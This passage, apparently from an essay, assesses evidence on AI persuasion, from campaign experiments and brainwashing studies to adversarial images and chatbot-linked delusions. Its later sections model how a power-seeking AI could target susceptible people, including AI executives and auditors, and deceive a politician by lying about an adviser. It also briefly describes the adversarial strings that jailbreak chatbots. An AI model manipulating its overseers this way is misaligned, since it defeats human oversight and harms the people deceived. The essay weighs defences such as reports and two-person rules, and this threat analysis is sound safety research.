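Even if a far better persuader moved every listener by 50 points, the average shift would still be less than 0.4 points if the effect faded at the same rate.

Because the three factors multiply, doubling the reach has the same effect as doubling the persuasiveness, and it's often easier. AI was less than twice as persuasive as elite debaters, but one video can easily have a thousand times as many viewers as another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research concluding that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in online mass persuasion.

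Fading matters only if time passes between the conversation and the decision. If the same 5% of people voted right after talking to the AI, the average shift would be more than 0.6 points instead of 0.1. Actions can also outlast the opinions behind them. Save the Children kept the money from the donation experiment after the AI's effect on giving had faded.

### What campaigns get from contacting voters

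Contacting voters in the last few weeks before an election leaves less time for the effect to fade, but in American general elections it mostly fails to change votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine of their own. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months changes the vote of about one person in 800. They think the earlier experiments could support an estimate of at most one in 175.

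Campaign contact long before an election often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect then faded. In one study, television ads gained a candidate 5.4 points at first but had no detectable effect later. So campaigns seem able to persuade people only when the election is far enough away that the effect fades before they vote.

Scarce attention can't be the whole explanation. Kalla and Broockman's experiments used doorstep conversations, so the voters received the message, and the vast majority had no other persuasive visit. Rival campaigns couldn't have cancelled the effect by responding, since they didn't know which voters were in the treatment group. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard whatever they care to remember, and fall back on party loyalty. Ballot measures carry no party labels, and campaign contact shifted votes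 on them by about 3 points.

These experiments are therefore better evidence for the strength of prior loyalties than for a shortage of attention. They are also a reason for caution about the AI results, because most of the AI experiments asked about policies, which are more like ballot measures than a choice between a Democrat and a Republican. An AI that moves people by 13 points on a policy might move them much less on a candidate in the month before a general election.

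Campaigns can sometimes do better by testing who is persuadable. Working America, the canvassing organisation that ran the nine new experiments, used early trials to find groups of voters who responded, then focused on those groups. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. The method finds persuadable voters only in some elections, and it takes a lot of money and skill. An AI that talked to thousands of voters a day could run such trials much more cheaply.

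### One ad, and 754 ads

Even when people are paid to watch political ads, the effects are small. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans, which tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race. Some people watched one or two campaign ads, and the control group watched a car insurance ad. A campaign ad changed how favourably people rated a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about one point out of 100. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

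The ads also had similar effects, whether they attacked or promoted a candidate and no matter who watched them. Professionals made all of them, so either the professionals were about equally skilled or skill makes little difference to a single ad. The second possibility would fit the apparent ceiling on how persuasive a 200-word message can be.

However, Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more ad in a race where ads had already aired hundreds of thousands of times. One pollster compared such experiments to feeding somebody a single potato chip and then checking their health.

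*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole advertising campaign. In the eight months before the 2020 election, a left-leaning group called Acronym spent $8.9 million on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It aimed the ads at about 1.7 million voters it considered persuadable and withheld them from a random control group of about 288,000. People in the treatment group got an average of 754 ads each, or about three a day. The campaign cost $4.46 per voter.

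The ads didn't change overall turnout. They seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point gap could matter in a very close state, but it's tiny for 754 attempts.

The study can't show whether the ads changed anyone's mind, because voting records list who voted but not whom they voted for. The 754 figure also counts ads that appeared on a screen, and many people presumably scrolled past nearly all of them. In a conversation, by contrast, the listener has to reply.

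### Ten minutes that lasted three months

The best-known example of lasting change from a short conversation is deep canvassing, in which volunteers talk with people at their doors about personal experiences. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where campaigners wanted to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The volunteers asked voters for their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when someone had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to connect that experience with what transgender people go through. A control group talked about recycling.

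The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average and made people's feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale. The treatment group was still more accepting three months later. After both groups watched an ad attacking a law against discrimination, support for the law fell in both, but the difference between them remained.

Even here, only 501 of the 1,825 people canvassers were looking for came to the door, although all of them had already answered a survey. If a campaign reached the same share of a population and kept the full 10-point effect among those it reached, the average shift would be under 3 points by the formula above.

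Later experiments found smaller effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three more experiments with 6,869 voters, on attitudes towards transgender people and unauthorised immigrants. The effects were between 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations, and in the immigration experiment they lasted at least four months. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.08 would be 2 points, about the size that AI's effect had shrunk to after ten months. The subjects and measures were different, but a good conversation with a stranger, human or AI, may typically have a lasting effect of only a point or two.

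The immigration experiment also complicates the finding that facts persuade best. Canvassers who only made arguments had no detectable effect, but those who also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, had one. The methods that reduce prejudice may differ from those that change opinions about policy. But stories don't guarantee a lasting effect. *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes?* reports that conversations about jail policy clearly changed opinions a week later but had limited effects after six months.

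In the contest with experts, the AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5% of theirs. The AI's effect might have been expected to fade faster, because psychologists generally expect attitudes to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. The AI sent long messages instantly, which may have left listeners little chance to think of objections.

### The argument that AI hasn't escaped

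Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI does little to remove the limits that have always constrained mass persuasion. They point out that the chaos many people predicted from AI in the 2024 elections didn't happen.

They argue in part that AI increases the supply of political content but not the time people have to read it, and they call attention "the main bottleneck". The internet was already full of falsehoods that hardly anyone looked at, and most of those who did had sought them out. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, so large amounts of AI text from unknown accounts would mostly go unread.

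Simon and Altay accept that conversations with AI can change people's minds, but doubt that campaigns can get enough people to have them. They cite an estimate that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to scale up than chatbot persuasion, and a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and 27% trusted it for that purpose. Simon adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people who dislike what an AI tells them will find reasons to dismiss it or stop listening, as they already do with politicians.

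This is a strong argument against the idea that AI text will swing elections through sheer quantity. It's weaker against an AI that people already talk to, and the 7% figure comes from a time when far fewer people used AI. The argument also concerns whole electorates, whereas a guard whose job is to read what an AI writes will have enough attention to give it.

Campaigns were experimenting with AI conversations by the 2026 US midterms. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of campaigns using AI to exchange texts with voters, including a July story from the broadcaster NPR and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. We can't infer from this use how many votes AI changes. A campaign could measure this by withholding its chatbot from a random group of voters, as Acronym did with its ads, and then asking both groups how they voted.

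### If the persuader keeps coming back

The 1.9 points are what remained of a single conversation, and a persuader with access to someone could simply have another. To go from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months at a steady rate, an effect has to keep about 83% of its size each month:

$$\left(\frac{1.9}{12.9}\right)^{1/10} \approx 0.83$$

Suppose that the AI has a conversation with the same person every month, and that each one adds a full 12.9 points to whatever is left of the earlier ones. The total would reach about 67 points after a year and level off near

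$$\frac{12.9}{1-0.826} \approx 74 \text{ points}$$

At that level, the person forgets as much each month as the next conversation adds. A shift of 74 points would take someone from firm opposition to firm support, and it's by far the largest effect that any calculation from these experiments suggests.

The steady rate is a simplification. In the 2025 study of British conversations, only about 40% of the effect was left after one month, so most of the fading probably happens early. If 40% remains after the first month and then fades steadily to 15% of the original effect by the tenth, the total effect of monthly conversations would reach about 48 points after a year and level off near 62. The total would grow more slowly than under a steady rate, but its final level would not be very different.

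The assumption that effects add up fully matters much more, and it can't be right in general. With one conversation a week, it would imply a shift of about 300 points on a 100-point scale. People who have already been persuaded have less room to move, and an AI that has made its 37 best claims has to repeat them or use worse ones.

The table compares full addition with two other possibilities. In the second row, a listener starts at 40 out of 100, and each conversation closes a fixed share of the remaining distance. In the third, later conversations only restore what the listener has forgotten.

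| How later conversations add up | Shift with one a month (points) | Shift with one a week (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds a full 12.9 points | 74 | About 300, which is impossible |
| Each closes 21.5% of the remaining distance | 37 | 52 |
| Each only restores the first effect | 13 | 13 |

All three rows are consistent with what we know about single conversations, so we can predict very little about the eventual effect of a long campaign from how fast one effect fades.

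Studies of repeated exposure mostly suggest that effects build up only weakly. The 754 ads and the eight weeks of hints from AI assistants had little effect, and Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. In laboratory experiments, repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, but Simon and Altay cite evidence that this effect disappears when people distrust the source. Repeated exposure to false statements by Trump made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

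Repetition can still matter for some beliefs. In one study, a month of conversations with a warm AI strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious, though a single conversation didn't.

These studies don't test the most important case, in which an AI openly argues for the same view every month with new arguments and researchers compare its listeners with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a priority for future research. Six monthly conversations would be enough to distinguish the rows of the table, since the expected shift is about 50 points under full addition and 13 under the third row.

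### When people come to the AI

Advertisers have to interrupt people, whereas hundreds of millions of people start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A persuader inside one of those chatbots could reach 50% of people instead of 5%. If half of all adults heard an argument from their assistant every month, and the second row of the table were right, average opinion would shift by about 18 points. This is the best reply to Simon and Altay, so results from advertising may be a poor guide to what AI could do.

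But people who open a chatbot to plan a holiday haven't agreed to spend 14 minutes on tax policy. If the chatbot raises the subject gently, it gets little of their attention, as the eight weeks of hints did. If it argues at length, it annoys them, and they can switch to a competitor. Fewer people ask it about politics, and those who do can ask other sources too.

The advantage also belongs mainly to whoever controls the assistant. An outside campaign has to persuade voters to open its messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to make it harder for unknown AI systems to reach people. They warn that the companies behind popular models could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions those models will argue for. An AI system that pursued its own goals through millions of everyday conversations would have the same access until someone noticed.

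Even that system would have to ration its users' time. If one 14-minute conversation a month is enough to maintain a single opinion, maintaining a hundred would take about 23 hours a month. A persuader with that much access might still change a few very important beliefs, but it couldn't keep changing everything a person thinks.

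## The closest known approaches to mind control

A captor can use as much of a prisoner's time as he likes. He can also control what the prisoner reads, whom he talks to and when he sleeps, and can use hunger and threats as well as words. Mind control would have to work through communication alone, so captors have a large advantage over anyone attempting it. If captors rarely change anyone's beliefs, someone who can only talk will probably do worse.

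### Prisoners of war in Korea

In the early 1950s, many Americans feared that China had discovered how to control minds. In *Brainwashing*, the social psychologist Edgar Schein traces the word "brainwashing" to a Chinese phrase and says people used it for systematic Communist efforts to win over non-believers through coercion. Schein had interviewed American prisoners returning from the Korean War in 1953.

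The captors asked for small things first. According to the international affairs blog Global Dashboard, they encouraged a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to share the list in a discussion group or on the radio. The blog quotes Schein as saying that "only a few men were able to avoid collaboration altogether", though most collaborated in ways that seemed trivial to them at the time.

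At the end of the Korean War, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner refused to go home. The 21 were about one in 200 of the American prisoners who survived. This is a rough measure of conversion, since some of them feared punishment for informing on other prisoners, and some real converts may have gone home and kept quiet. Still, far more prisoners collaborated a little than changed sides.

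In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein concludes that "brainwashing" was closer to intensive indoctrination. The Chinese removed leaders, held back letters from home and recruited informers to weaken the social ties that usually keep a person's opinions stable. This didn't always work. Qu reports in *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War* that many American prisoners rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist.

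The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reached a similar conclusion about civilians. For a 1961 book on thought reform, he interviewed 25 Westerners who had undergone it, mostly in Chinese prisons. Many came out feeling confused and guilty, but he considered only one a successful convert. According to a CIA review of *Coercive Persuasion*, the setting made it very hard for prisoners not to confess to something, but experts still disagreed about how far the prisoners gave way against their will.

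Refusals were far more common in American-run camps, where about 14,000 of the 21,000 Chinese prisoners chose not to return to China. But many of these men had fought for the Nationalists before the Communists won the civil war, and anti-communist prisoners used violence to control some of the compounds. Prior loyalties and force explain the difference better than American persuasion does.

### Workshops with unlocked doors

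In the 1970s, worried parents and newspapers accused Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church of brainwashing recruits at weekend workshops. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended one of these workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly one in ten joined, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than 5% of attendees were still members by then.

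By the standards of advertising, this is an impressive result, because full-time members gave up their jobs and homes. But Barker counted only people who had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group. If one in 50 of the people members approached had agreed, the lasting success rate among everyone approached would be below one in 1,000.

The workshops used mild isolation, since guests spent the weekend surrounded by friendly believers. But guests were free to leave, and about 90% of them didn't join. Barker's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the church had a technique that worked on anyone who attended.

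### The search for a method

The fear of brainwashing also led to research on more exotic methods. *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* (1961), edited by Albert Biderman and Herbert Zimmer, describes how writers linked the prisoners' compliance to laboratory work on drugs, hypnosis, sleep loss and isolation. In 1953 the CIA began a secret programme called MKUltra, which paid for about 150 projects on such methods, some using people who did not know they were in an experiment.

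By 1960, the CIA knew of no effective truth serum or "recruitment pill", according to an internal document that the journalist John Marks later quoted. In 1973 the agency destroyed most of the files from MKUltra, its mind-control research programme, so historians can't check everything it tried. Secret experiments with poor controls might also have missed a small effect. But an organisation with plenty of money, few scruples and years to look would probably have noticed anything close to mind control.

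The Human Ecology Fund, a CIA front, also helped pay for one of the best experiments on hypnosis. Two earlier researchers had reported that hypnotised people would handle dangerous snakes and throw acid at an assistant, while people who weren't hypnotised refused. Orne and Evans repeated the experiment with better controls in *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965). They asked Australian students to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid at someone. Hidden glass protected the students from the snake, and the experimenters secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before the last task.

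The most important comparison is between the hypnotised students and those who couldn't be hypnotised but were pretending to be. The hypnotist didn't know which students were pretending, so he put the same pressure on both groups.

| Group | What the experimenter seemed to expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised students | Obedience | Five attempted all three acts; a harmless lizard upset the sixth too much to continue |
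| Six students pretending to be hypnotised | Obedience | All six attempted all three |
| Six ordinary volunteers | Obedience | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of them refused the snake |
| Six ordinary volunteers | Refusal | Three reached for the snake; one attempted the acid tasks |
| University colleagues, outside any experiment | Refusal | None would attempt even the mildest task |

Hypnosis therefore wasn't necessary. Nearly all the students who obeyed said afterwards that they had felt safe because they believed, correctly, that responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt. Orne and Evans say that their experiment doesn't show whether hypnosis could make people do real harm, and they doubt that any laboratory could test it.

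The students' obedience is still remarkable, and it's a reason to distrust our intuitions about what people will refuse to do. Orne's *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* (1972) discusses Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give another person what looked like dangerous electric shocks. Psychiatrists guessed that about one person in 1,000 would continue to the strongest shock. Between 30% and 66% did, depending on the version of the experiment. An AI that people trusted as they trust scientists might get similar obedience, but it would first have to earn or fake that trust.

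Orne also looked for real crimes, but found no legal case in which hypnosis had led to destructive acts without a long and intense relationship that could explain them by itself. Experiments on whether hypnotised people can resist a suggestion they had decided in advance to refuse gave contradictory results. The strongest views on each side were impossible to refute, because one researcher said anybody who refused wasn't hypnotised deeply enough, and another said anybody who obeyed must have wanted to.

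Orne retells a story from 1889 about a woman in a Paris hospital who, under hypnosis, "stabbed" people with rubber daggers in front of visiting judges. When students then suggested that she undress, she woke up at once. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the modern view. According to Wagstaff (2008), in *Hypnosis and the Law*, most researchers now think hypnosis doesn't turn people into automatons.

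### Steering people without arguing

Captors, cults and hypnotists all speak to people who can understand what is being asked of them. Another possibility is to influence people's choices without their ever noticing, so that they have nothing to refuse.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an AI to steer people's choices in three simple games. In the first, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned them a cent. The AI tried to make people prefer one square by deciding in advance which would pay in each round, but it had to give both squares the same number of rewards.

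Researchers trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played a game of choosing between two squares for rewards. They then trained a second AI to steer the imitation toward a target square. It learned to place rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. When the AI was tested on 157 new people, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if they had chosen evenly. By DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula, that is a persuasion rate of 40%.

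In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. By choosing when the rarer shape appeared, the AI raised the number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds. In the third, people could entrust money to the AI, which decided how much to give back. It repaid generously at first, then kept more and more, and returned nothing in the last round. (A version with the goal of equal earnings made the outcome fairer.)

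These results show that an AI can learn people's habits from data and exploit them. But players had almost nothing at stake and no reason to prefer one square to the other. The AI also controlled what they earned, which is closer to bribery than to persuasion. Its strategies were also specific to the kind of player it was trained against. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an AI against a standard learning algorithm and then tested it on a model that imitated human players, the model chose the square the AI was steering it toward only 58% of the time.

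### Pictures that change what people see

Artificial neural networks provide the best reason to take stranger forms of control seriously. A change to a photograph that is too small for most people to notice can make an image-recognition system confidently mistake a vase for a cat. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. If brains have similar flaws, the right picture or sound might produce a chosen reaction without persuading the person of anything.

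Brains seem to share the flaw to a small extent. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered to make machines see different things. They asked, for example, which of two pictures of a vase looked more like a cat. With unlimited viewing time, people chose the version that the machines would choose about 54 to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that participants usually felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They could still see that both pictures showed a vase.

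Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They used networks hardened against adversarial examples to design changes to pictures, and flashed each picture for a fifth of a second. When people chose from nine categories of animal, 60% of their answers matched the category the researchers had picked, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

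The larger effect needed larger changes to the image. If the researchers measured brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 1, they altered each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255 on average, while Veerabadran and colleagues got a reliable bias with changes of at most 2 levels. A picture of a dog with changes that large may really look like a turtle, so people may have been accurately reporting what was there. Making people see a turtle also doesn't control what they do.

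The most precise control so far is over individual neurons in monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites in a monkey's visual cortex while it looked at pictures. Overnight they fitted a model to those recordings and used it to design almost invisible changes to new pictures. The next day, these changes pushed the neurons' activity in the chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about two and a half times as much as in unwanted directions.

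That is surprisingly close to the kind of input that the highest level of persuasive ability would require. But Gaziv and colleagues needed recordings from that particular animal's brain, and they had to design a separate change for each picture. Their model predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture. They also controlled a few neurons involved in vision, which is very far from controlling a belief or an action.

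### Chaos, bandwidth and copies of a brain

One reason to doubt that anyone could take that step with words or pictures alone is chaos, which limits predictions about brains as it does weather forecasts. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike (electrical pulse) from a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. Tiny differences therefore spread fast, and a detailed plan for someone's brain would soon go wrong. But people's behaviour is much more stable than their individual spikes. We can predict that a driver will stop at a red light without knowing the state of any neuron.

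Speech also carries too little information for anyone to rewrite a brain in detail with it. Human languages convey about 39 bits per second in speech, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 of them. At that rate, someone who listened for eight hours a day for a year would receive about 410 million bits. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, so this is about one bit for every 240,000 connections.

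However, a persuader doesn't need to rewrite the brain, and the best counter-argument comes from adversarial examples. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found near-gibberish strings of about 20 word fragments that made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. The chatbots had billions of parameters, but a few hundred bits were enough to change their behaviour. So a low-bandwidth channel doesn't protect a system from an attacker who knows what to send.

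Finding an effective input is much harder with a person than with a language model. Zou and colleagues could inspect the parameters of the models they searched on, calculate which changes would help, and test around a quarter of a million strings, with no memory carried over between tests. Testing that many strings on a person, at one every five seconds, would take about 15 days without sleep. The person would also remember earlier attempts and would presumably quit before the end.

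The search would be practical on an accurate copy of the listener, and the computing power required might not be an obstacle. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith guessed that a computer doing $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the speed of one advanced AI chip, could probably match the brain's abilities. A thousand such chips could then run a quarter of a million five-second rehearsals in about 20 minutes. Simulating every molecule would take vastly more computation, but a persuader might not need that much detail.

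The main obstacle is getting an accurate enough copy of the person. Nobody can read the wiring of a living person's brain, so the AI would have to infer how the person works from what they say and do. It could also search on artificial networks for inputs that work on people in general, though the results might not carry over. Strings that fool one chatbot often fool others, and in the image experiments some tricks that worked on networks also worked on people.

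There is also evidence that hardened image-recognition models go wrong when someone searches for extreme inputs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built 1,008 images on which pairs of these models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four models matched people's choices 49 to 51% of the time.

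That figure makes the models look worse than they are, because the two models in a pair always disagreed. Exactly one of them matched each human answer, so their combined score had to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These models are therefore useful but imperfect guides to human perception, and an AI that used one to search for inputs that strongly affect people would often find mistakes in the model instead of weaknesses in people.

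Some inputs bypass judgement completely. Flashing images can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and a Pokémon episode sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997. But a seizure disrupts the brain's control without handing it to somebody else. It's also much easier to disrupt a complicated system than to make it do something specific.

### Delusions and chatbots

The most dramatic changes of belief linked to AI have happened in ordinary use. Since 2025, psychiatrists and journalists have described people who, over weeks or months of talking to a chatbot, became convinced that they had made a world-changing discovery, that the chatbot was a conscious being with a mission for them, or that others were plotting against them.

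AI companies have published estimates of how common this is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 560,000 people. Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that about one conversation in 1,300 with its model Claude had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

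OpenAI's figure counts people who seemed unwell, whatever the cause. About 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, so many users would probably show signs of psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. In the countries studied, roughly 27 in every 100,000 people also develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of those 800 million users would develop one each year by coincidence.

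In 2025, Scott Alexander asked about 4,000 of his readers whether anyone close to them had developed a chatbot-related psychosis. From their answers, he estimated that between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000 develops one each year, depending on how strictly one defines it. His readers aren't typical, and they may not know what caused a friend's illness.

Clinical reports give more detail but don't show how common these cases are. Researchers at King's College London collected 17 cases in 2025, mainly from news stories. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata said that year that he had seen 12 patients in hospital with psychosis connected to AI. A Danish team searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, in several cases by worsening delusions. The study covered only people who already had a psychiatric diagnosis, so it couldn't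 show how often chatbots affect anyone else.

Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots cause these illnesses or amplify ones that were already developing. Those who favor amplification point out that many patients had a history of mental illness, and that people have long built delusions around new technologies such as radio and television. Even apparently new cases often have other explanations. Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been taking prescribed stimulants and sleeping very little.

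The case for causation is that a chatbot, unlike a television, responds to what a person says. If someone suggests that they have found a hidden pattern, the chatbot may agree and add details that make the idea seem more plausible. The person then suggests something stranger. A friend would usually object at some point. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered and agreed with users too much.

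Chatbots could cause psychosis in some people and amplify it in others, and amplification can do as much damage as causation if the illness would otherwise have stayed mild. National health registers might help settle the question. If chatbots cause much psychosis, new diagnoses should rise after a more agreeable model comes out, especially in the groups that use it most. But an effect at Alexander's lower estimate would be hard to see, because it would add only about 4% to the usual number of new cases.

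Whatever the cause, these cases differ from mind control because, as far as anyone knows, nobody chose the delusions. The chatbots mostly elaborated on the users' own ideas. To give a particular person a particular belief, an AI would have to steer against that person's inclinations, which is probably much harder. But the cases show that conversation can accompany far larger changes than the few points that experiments usually find.

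### Small averages and extreme cases

An experiment could easily miss changes like these. Suppose a chatbot moves one user in 10,000 by 80 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 80 / 10,000 = 0.008 points, far too small to detect. A study of 1,000 people would have a 90% chance of including nobody who reacted this way. Even the British study of nearly 77,000 people would include only about eight such people.

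Experiments also give everyone a similar amount of conversation, usually a few minutes. In ordinary use, people choose how much to talk, and someone thrilled by a chatbot's theories may come back for hundreds of hours, long after a person who found them silly would have quit. The most susceptible people therefore tend to get the most exposure, and the chatbot can affect them much more than any study of short conversations would suggest.

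Most people can experience some effects of hypnosis, but only a minority respond strongly, and Orne and Evans had to screen their volunteers to find six who did. Responsiveness is also stable. When researchers retested 50 people after 25 years, the new scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the old ones. The hypnotist's skill seems to matter much less, since the standard tests use a fixed script that a researcher can play from a recording.

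If susceptibility to chatbots is similar, an AI would gain more by finding the most susceptible people than by getting better at persuading everyone else. Researchers could study this by following heavy users for a year or more and recording how far each person's beliefs change, along with their sleep, health and earlier beliefs. They would need tens of thousands of volunteers to see even a few extreme cases, and a plan for stepping in when one appeared.

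## How much influence short of mind control can achieve

An AI might gain a lot of power by talking to people even if it can't control their minds. Presidents and generals run countries and armies, though they can't make an arbitrary person believe an arbitrary thing. An AI that can find the most susceptible people may not need many of them. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest routes by which AI might take over. Linch also worries about less dramatic harm, such as false beliefs that leave people worse at handling the arrival of superhuman AI.

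### A few people in the right places

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that an AI seeking power could choose its targets, start with the most susceptible, and try many at once. Its persuasion would therefore not have to work on any particular person, as mind control would.

Suppose that an AI approaches 100 people, and each has an independent 3% chance of agreeing to help it. The chance that at least one agrees is

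$$1-(1-0.03)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

All 100 could say, quite reasonably, that the AI would almost certainly fail to persuade them.

Choosing whom to approach helps even more. Suppose that 90 of the 100 people have a 1% chance of agreeing and the other ten have a 21% chance, so the average is still 3%. If the AI can identify those ten and approaches only them, it has about a 91% chance of persuading at least one.

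In the essay, the best people for an AI to persuade are the heads of AI companies. The essay argues that they rose to the top partly because they expect AI to turn out well, and that everyone is biased towards things they helped create. The AI would only have to convince one of them that it was safe and kind, which they already hope is true. It would then gain influence over a company whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and whose chatbot reaches nearly a billion people.

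This request is about as far as possible from Bryan Caplan's ten words, so his confidence is weak evidence about it. But the essay contains no evidence that these executives are unusually easy to fool, and they have heard more warnings about deceptive AI than almost anyone. The people who audit an AI might be more practical targets, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention them as a possible concern.

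A commenter on the essay imagines an AI that is likeable but not especially clever. Several talented people become attached to it and together introduce it to a politician, improve its abilities and discredit its critics. They cooperate easily because they all trust the same AI. The commenter admits that this would require young technical professionals, who seem surprisingly resistant to falling for chatbots.

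### What the 95% leaves out

The calculation assumes that the 100 attempts are independent and that nobody talks. Changing those assumptions makes a big difference:

| Situation | Chance that the AI gets what it needs |
|---|---|
| 100 independent targets, 3% each | 95% |
| The same, but a warning after the tenth attempt halves everyone's chance of agreeing | 81% |
| The same, but each refusal has a 5% chance of leading to a report that ends the attempts | 38% |
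| The same, with a 20% chance of a report | 13% |
| A 10% chance that the AI's approach works on 30% of people, and otherwise it works on nobody | 10% |
| Only five people can talk to the AI | 14% |
| Two people must both agree, and the AI tries 100 separate pairs | 9% |

Correlated resistance reduces a persuader's chance of success more than most other factors. In the fifth row, each person still has a 3% chance of being persuaded on average, but trying another thousand people would hardly help. People who guard the same AI share an employer, training and probably a set of warnings, so their resistance is likely to be correlated.

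Reports also matter much more than warnings, so a rule that shuts down an AI's conversations after the first credible report would protect people better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found in two experiments on political issues that a general warning cut attitude change by about 46%. That is different from halving the chance of winning someone over, but even if a warning did that, the AI would probably still succeed.

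The AI could avoid being stopped halfway by approaching all 100 people at the same time. But if 97 of them refused, and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. The AI would then have helpers but no secrecy, so the outcome would depend on what they could do before anyone reacted, and while someone can disable an alarm in a minute, taking over a government takes much longer.

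Requiring two people to agree seems to be a strong defence only if they decide separately. When they do, an AI that tries 100 pairs has a 9% chance of winning over both members of at least one pair. That chance rises to about 60% if a member the AI has persuaded then has a 30% chance of persuading the other. The missionaries' experience suggests that a colleague may be more persuasive than a stranger with the same message.

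### An adviser who is usually right

An AI may not need unusual skill with words to influence people who are used to following its advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* discusses tabletop exercises its writer has run based on AI 2027, a forecast of rapid AI progress. Players must decide how persuasive the AIs are at a stage when AI outperforms people at every remote job, and the writer thinks most players guess too low.

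In the essay's story of the politician and the longtime adviser, the politician first dismisses the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spends $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spends hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician learns to listen. Rivals who stop to check everything fall behind, so competition rewards trusting the AI. By the time the AI lies about the adviser, the politician has little reason to check that claim in particular.

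The essay argues that the AI has to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be vigilant all the time. It predicts that such an AI would get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a loyal adviser, but probably could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

Some evidence suggests that people defer to AI too readily. They tend to defer too little to human advisers, typically moving only about a third of the way towards the advice. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI nearly stopped people from admitting ignorance, even though its advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accurate answers made them consult the AI less and overrule it more, but this only partly restored their caution.

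Trust can also spread beyond the subjects where an AI has earned it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a tendency to infer broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task. A politician who found an AI good at budgets might therefore trust it on foreign policy too.

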